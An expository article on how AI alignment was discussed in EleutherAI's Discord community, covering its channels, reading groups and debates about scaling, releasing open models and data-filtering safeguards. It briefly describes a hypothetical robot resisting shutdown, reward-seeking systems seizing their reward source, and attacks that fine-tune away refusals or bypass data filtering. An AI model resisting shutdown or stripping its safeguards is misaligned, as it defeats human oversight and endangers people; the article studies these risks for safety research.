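# Alignment discussion on the EleutherAI Discord: channels, reading groups and debates

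## How a project to copy GPT-3 became a place to discuss alignment

EleutherAI is a research group that works on open language models and AI safety. It began in July 2020 on Discord, a chat service divided into communities (servers) with separate topic rooms (channels, written with a # sign). The first members wanted to copy GPT-3, a language model that the company OpenAI had announced that May but not released. Their server also became a place for daily discussion of alignment, the problem of making AI systems, especially very capable ones, pursue what their designers or users intend. Some participants trained models, while others knew the subject from LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked discussion sites where much of the argument about catastrophic risk from AI first appeared in writing.

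This account is based on retrospectives, interviews and forum posts, mostly by people who led the server. Only people who join can read the chat, so outsiders have little they can use to check the leaders' memories of its mood and purpose.

### GPT-3 and the argument about risk

A language model learns to predict the next word of a text. GPT-3 differed from its predecessor, GPT-2, mainly in size. It had 175 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), about 117 times as many as the largest GPT-2. The extra size gave it a new ability to do arithmetic, translate and unscramble anagrams after reading a few worked examples in its prompt, with no further training.

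The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen, in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), gave at least as much weight to the shape of GPT-3's scaling curve. Researchers had already measured scaling laws, which describe how a language model's prediction error falls as computing power, data and model size grow. The relation is roughly a power law. For computing power C, the error is close to a × C^(−b), where a and b are constants fitted to the measurements, so every tenfold increase in C multiplies the error by the same factor. Branwen had expected the curve to flatten at around 100 billion parameters, but GPT-3 was well past that size and the curve had not flattened. Branwen estimated that scaling to trillions of parameters might cost $10 million to $100 million, which is a lot for a university but very little for a government. Researchers could use the laws to forecast a model's error, but nobody could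 say in advance what a model would be able to do once its error fell further.

The worry about risk had a separate origin. Connor Leahy, one of EleutherAI's founders, explained it simply in a podcast interview, the Open Source Initiative's *Episode 3*. In his example, someone tells a robot to fetch coffee. The order leaves out nearly everything else the person cares about, so the robot breaks through the wall and runs over the cat. If the owner reaches for the off switch, the robot resists because it can't fetch coffee when it is off, even though it has no will to live.

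This story assumes a machine that plans towards a goal, whereas GPT-3 only continued text. Leahy conceded that planning was the one ingredient AI still lacked, but he argued by extrapolation that unless progress slowed, systems that carry out complex tasks on the internet would arrive within years. One of them, he said, would be given an instruction such as "maximise profit", which it could satisfy by hacking the stock exchange.

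Engineers can more easily put off an argument about a future machine of unknown design than one about a dangerous machine that may be a larger version of the model they are training. In VentureBeat's early 2021 article *Meet the people trying to replicate and open source OpenAI's GPT-3*, Leahy called GPT-3 strong evidence that current techniques might be enough to produce powerful models. Alignment research that starts from this premise, and so expects advanced AI to come from roughly today's methods, is called prosaic alignment. Because it needs large models to study, it is close to capabilities research, which aims to make AI systems more powerful, and members of the server would argue about where one stopped and the other began.

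### Leahy and GPT-2

Leahy had already been in one dispute over publishing a model. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 but withheld the full 1.5-billion-parameter version for fear of misuse. That June Leahy, then an undergraduate in Germany, announced that he had rebuilt it and would publish his copy on 1 July unless somebody changed his mind. In *Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane reconstructed the episode from interviews. Leahy told him that he had taken OpenAI's caution for corporate hoarding, and that withholding the model had made it more enticing. Rebuilding it took about 200 hours, and Google lent him computing power he valued at about $43,000.

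Jack Clark, OpenAI's head of policy, and two of the company's researchers spent an hour discussing the possible misuses with Leahy, including Russian disinformation. Leahy learned from the conversation but still planned to publish. He then spoke to Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group in Berkeley that did theoretical work on how to build a superintelligent system safely.

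Shlegeris granted that releasing this particular model would do little harm. But he argued that some later system will be dangerous, and that its makers will be more likely to take the time to check it if other researchers accept delay and do not ridicule or outrun whoever asks for it. He saw GPT-2 as an early chance to establish that custom, and thought publishing the copy would help to break it. By Shevlane's account, Leahy reversed his position on the spot because he did not want to become the famous first case of someone who refused to cooperate.

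The copy was also poor. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, it scored 109.47 against GPT-2's 8.63, where lower is better. Readers on LessWrong therefore disagreed about the decision to withhold it. One commenter under *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, a 2019 post that collected the documents, called the decision symbolic and suspected that attention from prestigious people had persuaded Leahy. The poster replied that a friendly hour with OpenAI, the most prestigious party involved, had not changed Leahy's mind. This reply is reasonable but not conclusive, because Leahy already admired MIRI's work. The decision soon stopped mattering in practice, since two students at Brown University published a comparable model in August and OpenAI released the original in November.

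Leahy came out of the episode with contacts in the alignment community, free access to Google's specialised AI chips (TPUs), and a reason to take infohazards seriously. Infohazards are that community's term for true information whose spread could cause harm.

### The founding

Those chips made the next project conceivable. In the summer of 2020, Leahy was spending time on a machine-learning Discord server that belonged to the programmer Shawn Presser. According to EleutherAI's first-year retrospective (2021), a new paper made training very large models look almost feasible, and Leahy jokingly proposed that they try it. Leo Gao, who wrote as "bmk", replied, "this but unironically". Discussion of the subject filled Presser's channels for a while, and then the group moved to a new server, which opened on 7 July 2020 as LibreAI. EleutherAI names Leahy, Gao and Sid Black as the server's founders.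 It took its present name, from the Greek for liberty, later that month.

The group did not expect to get far. Even with Google's help, the team told VentureBeat, training a model of GPT-3's size would have taken more than two years. Around the end of 2020, a cloud company called CoreWeave offered its own hardware in return for an open model that its customers could use. The group then published a series of models with open weights, meaning that anyone could download, run and change the trained parameters. GPT-Neo came out in March 2021 and GPT-J in June. The largest, GPT-NeoX-20B, followed in February 2022 with 20 billion parameters, about a ninth as many as GPT-3. By the end of that year, other groups had published models as large as GPT-3, so the original goal was no longer worth pursuing.

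Accounts differ on how much alignment had to do with the founding. The first-year retrospective called safety research a primary motivation from the start. On the Open Source Initiative's podcast, Leahy described bored hackers looking for something fun during the pandemic, who asked only later whether the project was a good idea. In May 2023, Curtis Huebner, who led the group's alignment work that year, wrote for EleutherAI that many core members had thought alignment important without making it their main focus. They talked about it, in #alignment and elsewhere, while they built other things. Huebner's account is the most credible, partly because someone writing to promote alignment research had no motive to play down its early role. It also fits the other two, since the founders were already concerned about alignment when they started, but organised work on it came later.

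### A space for machine-learning people

In an interview after he founded Conjecture, an alignment company, Leahy went further and said that the server's character was deliberate. He said it was open to the wider machine-learning community and kept to that community's norms. Its members had standing because they built models themselves, so they could not be dismissed as outsiders discussing abstract theory. Within the server, alignment was a high-status subject that a serious engineer could raise without embarrassment. By his account, people came because of the large models and encountered the argument about AI risk among others who trained them.

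Leahy's second point, "We are ML researchers", needs some adjusting. Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022), in *EleutherAI*, an account of the group by five of its members, report that most early participants came from outside academic machine learning. They were software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields. In July 2020 their reputation as researchers rested on little more than Leahy's failed copy of GPT-2. It began to grow when the group published the Pile, a large collection of training text, on New Year's Day 2021, and grew further with the GPT-Neo models. The group says the strong public interest in those models surprised it. Few members had credentials, so the group's reputation came from finished work. Leahy's description therefore fits the server better from 2021 onwards than when he opened it.

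At least one member's history follows the path that Leahy described. Shivanshu Purohit, an engineer, heard of the server in August 2020, when he was annoyed at having no access to GPT-3, and came to watch the attempt to copy it. In EleutherAI's first-year retrospective, he wrote that the general focus on alignment there had led him to think about AI safety for the first time. A retrospective that a group publishes about itself tends to include such stories and leave out people who read the alignment channel and weren't interested.

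### Jokes, guesses and failed experiments

The same retrospective reprinted a remark by a member called Zermelane, who found the server "an unexpectedly terrifying place" where people chatted about artificial general intelligence taking the Earth apart as cheerfully as they discussed their projects and good benchmark results. Gao joked about the danger too. He compared the work to the Manhattan Project, whose physicists had considered whether an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, except that here the funding was five orders of magnitude smaller and "atmospheric ignition is the default rather than the unlikely outcome".

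Phang and colleagues trace some of this tone to Discord, which people associate with video games, and they think the tone helped the research. In a light-hearted setting, members described the details of their code, offered conjectures they could only partly support and reported failed experiments. Journals rarely publish failures, and newcomers who know about them can avoid repeating them. Almost everything happened in writing, so anyone who joined could search old conversations and see how a project had gone wrong. The drawback was that, although the group could consider carefully whether to release a finished model, it could not vet every message for infohazards and relied on members' judgement instead.

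One example of a half-formed thought is a message about infinite value that AI_WAIFU wrote in early 2022 and EleutherAI reprinted in its second retrospective. In standard decision theory, an agent chooses the policy π with the highest expected utility, Σ P(M) × U(M(π)), where M is a world the agent might be in, P(M) is the probability of that world, and U is the value of what happens there under the policy. If U has no upper limit, the sum can grow without end, and then no policy is best. AI_WAIFU proposed rescaling utility separately within each world, so that the best available policy scores 1 and the worst scores 0. The sum then stays finite, and an agent unsure whether its world is finite or infinite takes both possibilities into account.

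The author measured value in catgirls in the example and admitted to having proved nothing. The idea also has a clear drawback, because a world in which the agent's choice hardly matters now counts as much as one in which everything depends on it. Journal reviewers would want that addressed before publication, while in a chat channel somebody could simply point it out. Quintin Pope, another member, thought the server's main virtue was being "wrong in interesting and useful ways".

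### Who led the alignment talk

Leahy and Gao set the direction of the early alignment discussion. Both had left for full-time alignment work elsewhere by mid-2022, although Gao still took part in the server's discussions. Huebner, also known as AI_WAIFU, then became the central figure. EleutherAI gave both of his names in its March 2023 announcement that the server was becoming a non-profit institute led by Huebner, Purohit and Stella Biderman. The Decoder's *EleutherAI went from Discord coders to a truly open AI research organization* listed Huebner as head of alignment, Purohit as head of engineering, and Biderman as executive director and head of research.

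Biderman, a mathematician, had joined the server in its first summer, when a friend thought its people and ideas might lift her low mood. After the founders left, she spent the summer of 2022 planning the reorganisation that produced the institute.

Nora Belrose joined through a project channel that a friend had mentioned to her. She took over an unfinished method for reading a model's provisional predictions from its inner layers, which is part of interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained model. Her work grew into several projects, some on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting a model to report information it has learned even when its training does not reward doing so. In December 2026 EleutherAI's *Staff* page listed Biderman as executive director and Belrose as head of interpretability. It no longer listed Huebner, and it listed no head of alignment.

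## How the channels and reading groups worked

### From one channel to many

At first, members discussed alignment mainly in one channel, #alignment, and few of them worked on alignment. EleutherAI said in its *FAQ*, part of which dates from October 2020, that its alignment work and its software for testing models particularly needed contributors. Beginners in AI could read along and speak about what they knew, but the group described its server as a place for research, not education. It sent anyone who wanted introductory help to other servers, listed in its #communities channel.

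The #alphafold channel, where members were replicating the protein-structure program AlphaFold2, attracted so many biologists and chemists that the group had moved to its own server by June 2021, according to EleutherAI (2021). Alignment discussion stayed on the main server and gained more channels. In its second retrospective, EleutherAI reported a marked rise in conversation about AI safety under the heading "January 2021 – March 2022". The preceding section covers the second half of 2021, so the heading should probably begin "January 2022".

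Members discussed interpretability and mesa-optimisation, the possibility that training produces a model with a goal different from the one its designers trained it for. Others preferred more abstract problems, such as how to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. Some entered a contest for solutions to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge and won prizes or honourable mentions.

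By December 2022, newcomers had a channel named #alignment-beginners, and more experienced members had #alignment-general. Both names appear in a LessWrong comment from that month, but the channels may be older. Having a channel for beginners was a change from the approach in the early FAQ, at least for alignment.

The number of project channels also grew in this period. In the second half of 2022, Stella Biderman opened #interpretability-over-time for Pythia, a set of language models of different sizes for studying how models change during training. Curtis Huebner's May 2023 EleutherAI post, *The past and future of AI alignment at Eleuther*, calls this channel #interpreting-across-time and mentions a companion, #interpreting-across-depth. Another project worked on eliciting latent knowledge. EleutherAI's *Alignment* explains the project's premise that people will not always be able to check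 whether a clever model's claims are true. The researchers therefore look for the model's knowledge in its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text.

Nearly a dozen people were soon writing papers on these subjects. The original channel became overcrowded, and the organisers gave interpretability its own section of the server. In the LessWrong discussion *Creating a Discord server for Mechanistic Interpretability Projects*, a commenter told the proposer that EleutherAI already had a "pretty active" group of interpretability channels.

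### Open by default, and what it cost

EleutherAI had no membership list. Anyone could join the server, and anyone who called themselves a member was one. Newcomers could immediately read every channel except a few private ones for moderators and administrators. Phang and colleagues compare this to a laboratory where visitors can wander the halls and listen to people at work.

Some channels were for general discussion and others for particular projects. Someone with a research question usually ran the first experiments alone, then recruited volunteers in the chat and asked for a share of the group's computing power. A project that got this far might get its own channel. Other members could read the channel for updates, and sometimes they fixed a bug.

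Other open groups did more of their work in private. BigScience, an international collaboration that also built a large language model, worked in an invitation-only Slack. LAION, which publishes image datasets, had a public Discord server but did much of its research in private threads and on a second, private server. EleutherAI limited its openness too, deciding against adding Discord conversations to the Pile, its collection of training text, because people who chat on Discord may not expect their messages to end up in a public dataset.

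Phang and colleagues wrote in October 2022 that having few discussion channels made conversations overlap and sometimes become chaotic, but they thought this worth tolerating because people also came across work they would never have looked for. Adding channels makes conversations easier to follow but makes such discoveries less likely. This matters particularly for alignment, because Connor Leahy justified the server partly by arguing that people who came for the models would encounter the argument about risk. They are less likely to encounter it if alignment has its own section, which an engineer can more easily avoid.

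Outsiders could also take an idea from the chat and publish it without credit, and a company or well-funded university group could often carry out the work faster than volunteers. EleutherAI's members tried to establish priority by writing up findings on their blog and even by citing their own tweets. This did not always work, and they accepted that working in public meant sometimes losing credit. They did not say how often this happened.

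Harmful information was a harder problem than lost credit, since the group could not screen the chat for it. A dangerous idea can also hurt people who never joined the server, and nobody can take it back once others have read it. EleutherAI's second retrospective includes a joke that Leahy founded his company, Conjecture, partly so that he could legally force employees not to share infohazards.

Written chat also let people in distant time zones take part. The few regular voice meetings were a casual weekly chat, the reading groups and some alignment discussion groups, so some of the discussion about alignment left no searchable text.

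### A question in #alignment-general

*Looking for an alignment tutor*, a LessWrong post dated 17 December 2022, gives a user's view of the channels, which is rare (GreaterWrong, 2022). JanB wrote it in the last year of a PhD in machine learning and offered to pay for about an hour of conversation a week.

JanB already knew most of the introductory reading and had fairly advanced questions. One concerned reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and training strengthens the ones that earn a reward. JanB understood why a system that wanted reward would seize control of whatever dispenses it, a failure known as wireheading, but did not see why training with rewards should produce a system that wants them. The doubt is serious because training strengthens whatever behaviour led to the reward, so the system may end up pursuing something else that tended to come with it.

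One commenter suggested asking in EleutherAI's alignment channels. Another agreed, saying that insightful replies usually came the same day and that answering other people's questions had also been useful. They thought JanB's questions resembled those in #alignment-general, and gave an example asked there the day before. The commenter had the impression from Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible* that inverse reinforcement learning was an important direction for alignment, but people on the server and the Alignment Forum mostly discussed reinforcement learning from human feedback. The question was whether the two were the same.

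The commenter called the replies helpful but did not repeat them. The usual answer is that both methods infer what people want from what people do, but they use different behaviour as evidence. In inverse reinforcement learning, the program watches a person perform a task and looks for a reward function, a rule for scoring outcomes, that would make sense of the person's actions. In learning from human feedback, the person usually compares two of the model's outputs and picks the better one. A second model then learns to give each output a score, r, that predicts these choices. A common formula is

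P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

The probability is one half when the two scores are equal and approaches 1 as A's lead grows. Reinforcement learning then trains the original model to produce outputs with high scores.

For language models, comparisons have a practical advantage over demonstrations, because a reader can often tell which of two summaries is better without being able to write a good one. Demonstrations can also be ambiguous. A driver who brakes gently may care about the passengers, the fuel bill or the tyres, and a program that infers the wrong motive will behave differently from the driver on a new road. But people giving feedback sometimes prefer an answer that only looks right.

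One user's recommendation doesn't show how many questions went unanswered. Still, the user was replying to a stranger's request on another site, not writing a retrospective for EleutherAI.

### An idea posted in chat

Members also used the chat to try out ideas of their own. AI_WAIFU's message about infinite value, which opened by announcing a "galaxy-brain idea", proposed rescaling utility within each possible world. If a policy achieves a value u in some world, its rescaled score there is

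(u − worst) / (best − worst),

where "best" and "worst" are the values that the best and worst available policies would achieve in that world.

To illustrate with numbers that are not from the message, suppose an agent is equally likely to be in a small world, which offers 0 to 10 units of value, or a large one, which offers 0 to 1,000,000. It must choose between two policies.

| | Small world | Large world | Average in units | Average after rescaling |
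|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 10 units (score 1) | 500,000 units (score 0.5) | 250,005 | 0.75 |
| Policy B | 0 units (score 0) | 1,000,000 units (score 1) | 500,000 | 0.5 |

The ordinary average favours B, and the rescaled one favours A. The appeal of rescaling is clearer when the large world is unlikely. With ordinary averages, the agent should choose B even if the chance of being in the large world is only about 1 in 50,000, so it will neglect the world it is almost certainly in. After rescaling, it should choose B only if the large world has a probability above two thirds.

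Because the rule ignores the size of the stakes, one unit in the small world counts for as much as 100,000 in the large one. If the units were lives, an agent facing even odds would give up 500,000 people in the large world to save ten in the small one. Multiplying everything in the large world by a thousand would not change the agent's choice.

The proposal also has trouble with the infinite cases that prompted it. In some worlds, there is a better policy for every policy, so there is no best value to put into the formula. AI_WAIFU suggested measuring the extremes with ordinal numbers, which continue counting past infinity, but ordinary division doesn't work on them. The score would need a different definition before an agent could use it in those worlds.

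### The reading groups

For people who wanted more structure than chat, EleutherAI ran a beginners' course in alignment, adapted from AGI Safety Fundamentals, a course that began in Cambridge. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of what people can.) The AI researcher Richard Ngo compiled the original course's curriculum, *AGI Safety Fundamentals alignment curriculum*, for people from a wide range of backgrounds to read alone or in a discussion group.

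*AGI safety fundamentals curriculum and application* describes the format of the original course. Participants read for eight weeks and then did a project. The organisers put them in groups of four to six people with similar knowledge, and each group met with a facilitator for an hour and a half each week. Roughly the first half covered the reasons for thinking that advanced AI might be dangerous, and the second half covered technical proposals for making it safe.

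It is unclear how much EleutherAI changed this plan. Phang and colleagues wrote in October 2022 that the group would publish its own version of the curriculum, but there is no public sign that it did. EleutherAI's retrospective places the course in the period that ended in March 2022, but doesn't name the organisers, date the sessions or mention recordings. The group also didn't report how many people finished.

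The interpretability reading group was for people who already followed the research. Its members looked for new papers and invited the authors to present them. Members could ask the person who had run an experiment why it worked or what had failed along the way, details that published papers often leave out. EleutherAI considered this the most notable of its reading groups. Here too it did not list speakers, papers or meeting dates, so its judgement is difficult to check.

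Reading groups on other subjects are better documented. One studied diffusion models, which generate images by learning to remove noise from them. Its organiser created a public folder of materials in September 2022 and last updated it in August 2023, according to *Diffusion Reading Group at EleutherAI*, an entry in Ecosyste.ms' catalogue of open-source projects.

A later group, on machine-learning scalability and performance, held its first session on 30 November 2024. The presenter's page, *EleutherAI ML Perf Reading Group* (2024), includes a recording. The session covered the design of graphics processors (GPUs), the software that programs them and passes data between them, and common reasons training runs slowly. The group read no papers that day because the presenter wanted everyone to have the background first. This was ordinary capabilities research, although people who study the safety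 of large models need the same engineering.

EleutherAI's public announcements for 2025 and 2026 mention no alignment reading group. Its news posts between June 2025 and May 2026 cover a text dataset, a coalition on testing AI and a summer research programme. *Building the Global Research Community* describes the programme as five weeks of online research, under experienced mentors, for people with little research experience, and lists no reading groups on any subject. A small alignment group could still exist, since the performance group may have continued into 2025 and members can arrange a meeting on Discord without announcing it elsewhere.

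## What members disagreed about: scaling, releasing models and the chances of success

Members disagreed about how capable language models would become as they grew, whether the group should publish its own, and how to keep working on alignment when success looks unlikely. They argued about this in blog posts, forum comments and interviews as well as in the chat, and some outsiders took part.

### How far scaling would go

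Leo Gao set out both sides of the disagreement about scaling in June 2021, in a long Alignment Forum post about what larger language models would mean for alignment. He wrote that members had gained an intuition for scaling by training models, and that alignment researchers elsewhere might not have it. He was giving his own views, not the group's, and he expected experiments to prove him wrong within a year.

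Gao argued that a model can predict text perfectly only if it also models whatever caused people to write the text. He granted that other methods can be more efficient for a narrow set of texts. A model trained only on Wikipedia could learn which words tend to go together and never represent a sunset or a goose. If the developers then add millions of tweets, that model has to learn most of its word patterns afresh, while one that represents people and what they see can reuse nearly everything. As the data becomes more varied, modelling the world becomes the more efficient method. Gao compared this to imitating a coin toss. A random number generator is enough to imitate a list of heads and tails, but imitating a high-definition video of the toss may require simulating the coin. He admitted that there was little experimental evidence for his argument.

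The fitted scaling curve falls towards zero error as computing power grows, but the actual error must level off above zero because nobody can predict text perfectly. In Gao's weak scenario, progress slows until further gains cost too much, and models never reason well enough to be dangerous. In his strong scenario, the error follows the curve down to the lowest level possible, and by then the model has learned how the people who write text think.

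Gao expected grammar to come long before reasoning in either case, because training rewards a model for its average success over all words. Suppose learning a rule of grammar cuts the error by 0.5 on one word in ten, while learning to reason cuts it by 5 but only on one word in a thousand. The grammar rule lowers the average error by 0.05, and reasoning lowers it by 0.005, a tenth as much. A model might therefore spend most of its growth memorising the names of small towns, run out of easy gains, and then improve quickly at logic, with almost no sign of this beforehand in the error curve. Gao thought this also explained the arguments about GPT-3, which wrote fluently but reasoned, in some people's view, like a three-year-old.

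Both scenarios assume that developers train models only to predict text. Gao noted that a training objective that rewarded logical coherence would undermine his analysis and bring capable models sooner. He saw a hint that this was possible in GPT-3, whose writing became much more coherent with even light selection among its outputs. Picking the best of n outputs applies about log₂(n) bits of selection, so choosing from 16 applies only 4 bits.

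Developers have since done something close to this. They still begin with text prediction, but then use reinforcement learning to strengthen answers that people prefer and solutions that a program can check. The resulting systems are far more capable than the weak scenario allowed. In autumn 2026 the safety researcher Kyle O'Brien described a fleet of Claude models automating his experiments around the clock (*Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, 2026). But this doesn't show that prediction alone would have been enough, or that reasoning would have arrived suddenly, so neither scenario has had a clean test.

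Gao thought the most interesting and riskiest research direction was to extract a model of human values from a language model. A language model that understands people should contain some representation of what they care about. Researchers could train the model further on a rough stand-in for good behaviour and hope that it learned to use that representation, or they could look for the representation directly with interpretability tools. Gao gave this roughly a 10% chance of working. Even if it worked, he wanted to use the result only to help solve the harder problem of aligning stronger systems.

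A reader of the post worried about another program searching for whatever scored highest on such a model. DeepDream, which alters pictures to increase activity in an image-recognition network, tends to fill them with dogs, and a search for maximum "human value" could produce something equally strange. Gao had conceded in the post that the extracted model might not hold up under such a search, and he suggested making it one part of a larger reward system.

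A modest version of the idea is now routine, since the reward models used in learning from human feedback are usually fine-tuned language models. Gao also proposed changing the training data to make useful concepts easier to learn, and later work gives this some support. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* (2026), researchers found that discussion of AI in the training data made models less aligned, while adding synthetic documents about well-aligned AI cut misaligned behaviour from 45% to 9%. But they measured behaviour, and a model can behave well without containing a dependable account of human values.

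### The case for releasing models

By mid-2021, people had repeatedly raised safety concerns about EleutherAI's replication of GPT-3. EleutherAI replied in *Why Release a Large Language Model?* that safety researchers needed real models. Some abilities, such as learning a task from a few examples, become noticeable only at large sizes, and interpretability researchers need the parameters themselves. The group took seriously the possibility that the first AI to transform society would be a scaled-up version of existing models. GPT-3 had caused no catastrophe, so it seemed safe to study models of that size before larger ones became dangerous. But the group said it would not release a model of unprecedented size, such as one with a quadrillion parameters (nearly 6,000 times as many as GPT-3), because nobody could know what it might do.

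EleutherAI also thought that keeping its copy private would achieve little. It argued that more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3 was done when OpenAI published the paper, which showed every developer that a simple design worked if it was big enough. Several companies had already built similar models. The group expected a few dangerous actors to do nearly all the harm and thought trying to keep the technology from them was futile. On disinformation, it called language models a "Photoshop for text" and said society needed to study the problem and develop defences.

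The 99% figure is a judgement, and EleutherAI did not show how it reached it. The group's own record casts doubt on its other argument, that if volunteers with donated computing power could build such a model, just about anyone could. Even with capable engineers and free hardware, it had built only a model a ninth of GPT-3's size by early 2022. A free download helped a person with a small budget a lot but did little for a government.

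Connor Leahy recalled that some alignment researchers had told him to use GPT-2 and asked him to name three experiments that required a larger model. He said he could have, but he thought people learned most by building large models and studying them closely. Early demand for access was mixed. EleutherAI offered partly trained versions of GPT-NeoX-20B to anyone who asked and reported no serious requests. But within a week of Pythia's release, two papers had cited it and a dozen people had written to EleutherAI. Leahy also cited interpretability research that used GPT-J.

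### Objections from outside

A commenter from EleutherAI explained the group's position under a LessWrong post by Hobbhahn and Räuker about whether safety work speeds up AI. The commenter said that the group's models were far behind the best ones and so added very little to capabilities, and that alignment research that would carry over to advanced AI might well require large models. Someone replied that open models did help safety research but could help researchers with no interest in safety just as much.

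Hobbhahn and Räuker estimated that only about one AI paper in a hundred concerned safety. If downloads of released models followed the same pattern, nearly all would go to people working on something else. But researchers at large companies already had better models, and independent safety researchers had few alternatives. The objection to release therefore applies most to companies and academics who had no comparable model and did not work on safety.

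The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to reduce risks to humanity's future, also had doubts about EleutherAI and turned down an application from Leahy. According to a person involved in the decision, the fund thought EleutherAI was mostly doing capabilities research but would have considered paying some of the same people to work on alignment. Open Philanthropy, a much larger grant-maker, later recommended $2.6 million over three years for EleutherAI's interpretability research. Stella Biderman, who discussed the work with Open Philanthropy alongside Nora Belrose, said the process was very easy. The two decisions are consistent, since the fund had objected to building models and the grant paid for studying them.

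### Secrecy and openness among members

In a 2022 interview with Michaël Trazzi, Leahy said that EleutherAI had never favoured publishing everything. He said the group had discovered at least two advances in capabilities before anyone else and had kept them secret. One was chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. The group published that idea later, and he did not name the other. His account is hard to check, since there would be no public record of discoveries the group kept secret.

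Leahy thought the group had handled infohazards well for an open community, but he chose a stricter rule for his company, Conjecture, which would keep research and models private by default. He expected that researchers trying to make models safer would accidentally find ways to make them more powerful. Conjecture planned to ask outside alignment researchers what it should release. Leahy also wanted employees to be able to argue for secrecy without harming their careers.

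Belrose took the opposite view in EleutherAI's second retrospective. She wrote that too many people concerned with alignment thought open models and open publishing were bad for the world, either because they sped up AI or because they helped the wrong people. She disagreed "pretty strongly" and valued EleutherAI for its transparency. She also said that much of her own research would have been impossible without its computing power and volunteers. Her experience is good evidence that an open group can help a researcher, but it doesn't address the risk of misuse. A weakness of Leahy's policy is that outsiders can't check or build on work they never see.

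### One attempt to add it up

Trazzi tried to estimate whether EleutherAI had done more good than harm. He set the harm of publishing the GPT-3 paper at −1 and gave each of the group's effects a range he thought 80% likely to contain the true value.

| Effect | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing the Pile | −0.4 | −0.1 |
| Interesting machine-learning researchers in scaling | −0.1 | −0.025 |
| Possible harm from future open models | −1 | −0.1 |
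| Publishing GPT-J | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| Interesting machine-learning researchers in alignment | 0.2 | 1 |
| Core members moving into alignment work | 0.25 | 1 |
| Interesting alignment researchers in prosaic alignment | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Giving both groups a place to talk | 0.35 | 0.8 |
| **Sum** | **−1** | **3.275** |

Trazzi added up the low ends of the ranges, did the same with the high ends, and concluded that the group had plausibly done net good. He acknowledged that probabilities don't combine this way. Each effect has about a 10% chance of falling below its range, but eight separate estimates are unlikely to all be that far off in the same direction, so some errors will cancel out.

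If the errors are independent and follow bell curves, the half-width of the total's range is the square root of the sum of the squared half-widths, which is 0.84. Simple addition gives 2.14. The 80% range for the total is then about 0.3 to 2.0, and Trazzi's wider range would contain the answer about 99.9% of the time. But his errors are probably not independent. If he overrated how far conversation changes people's careers, he overrated several of the benefits at once, and correlated errors like these widen the range. It would become as wide as his only if all eight errors were perfectly correlated.

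The corrected range is entirely above zero, but only because Trazzi assumed large benefits. Some of these benefits overlap, since the people who changed careers may be among those the conversations persuaded. He made the estimate after long talks with Leahy and a developer of GPT-J, and did not list GPT-NeoX-20B separately.

Trazzi also asked what else the leaders could have done once the project was under way, since they could hardly tell volunteers who had worked for months that the models would stay private. A reader replied that this kind of momentum is one way people end up creating catastrophic risks.

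### From releasing models to making them safer

EleutherAI still says that decisions about AI should not be left only to the companies that develop it for profit. It now also works on safeguards that still work after users download a model, and runs a programme on them with the safety organisation FAR.AI. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can train it to refuse dangerous requests and screen what users ask, but anyone who has the model's parameters can bypass the screening and fine-tune the refusals away.

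In *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), the group worked with the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford to test whether removing text related to biological weapons before training would keep a model from learning that material. EleutherAI's blog post of the same name explains that a program first searched more than 400 million documents for about 6,000 specialised terms. In the two-stage version, a small language model then reviewed any document containing at least two of them. The filtering added less than 1% to the computation required. The researchers trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on filtered and unfiltered text and gave them about 1,200 multiple-choice questions on knowledge related to biological risks. The best filtered models scored close to chance and lost little general knowledge. Even after fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (words or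 parts of words) from relevant scientific papers, they scored below the unfiltered model.

Filtering did not stop a model from using information in its prompt. When the researchers supplied the abstract that contained an answer, the filtered models did almost as well as the unfiltered one. Circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's processing of dangerous subjects, worked better against this kind of attack, but fine-tuning easily removed it. No defence the team tested withstood attacks that combined fine-tuning with information in the prompt.

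O'Brien wrote in autumn 2026 that the paper may have overstated the benefits of filtering. In 2025 he had thought that an attacker who already had the right documents would gain little from a model. He changed his mind because of the help he now gets from AI in his own work. O'Brien is building a separate laboratory, Geodesic Research, so he was not stating EleutherAI's policy.

Experiments by other groups also suggest that filtering helps but is not enough. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. They filtered out medical text, then periodically trained the model to get worse at predicting some of the removed text. At about a billion parameters, a model trained with filtering alone needed 0.1 million tokens of fine-tuning to predict medical papers as well as a model trained on unfiltered data. A model that also received the additional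 training needed 2.09 million, about 20 times as many but still very few. The test was easier to pass than EleutherAI's because a model can improve its predictions partly by learning how medical papers are written.

Model size may also matter. In Glarou and Jaggi's tests, larger models recovered from filtering alone about as easily as smaller ones. But *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that restoring knowledge of viruses to models trained on proteins became harder as the models grew.

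Other developers of open models now discuss the same trade-off. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) notes that a release is irreversible and recommends the most open option that the evidence supports, with staged releases to give defenders time to prepare. EleutherAI also made release depend on risk in 2021, when it promised to withhold an unprecedentedly large model. It used size as the warning sign, whereas developers can now test for particular dangerous abilities.

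### Whether to expect success

On 1 April 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, published a LessWrong post announcing a "Death with Dignity" strategy. He wrote that humanity would not solve alignment in time and that people should aim to help it die with slightly more dignity. The date and the mock announcement made some readers wonder whether he was joking, but his colleagues later said the argument was serious.

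Yudkowsky measured dignity by the logarithm of the odds of survival. If the probability of survival is p, the odds are p / (1 − p), and each doubling of the odds earns one point. Raising the chance of survival from one in a million to two in a million therefore earns about as much as raising it from one third to one half, although someone who counted only the change in probability would see almost no reason to attempt the first.

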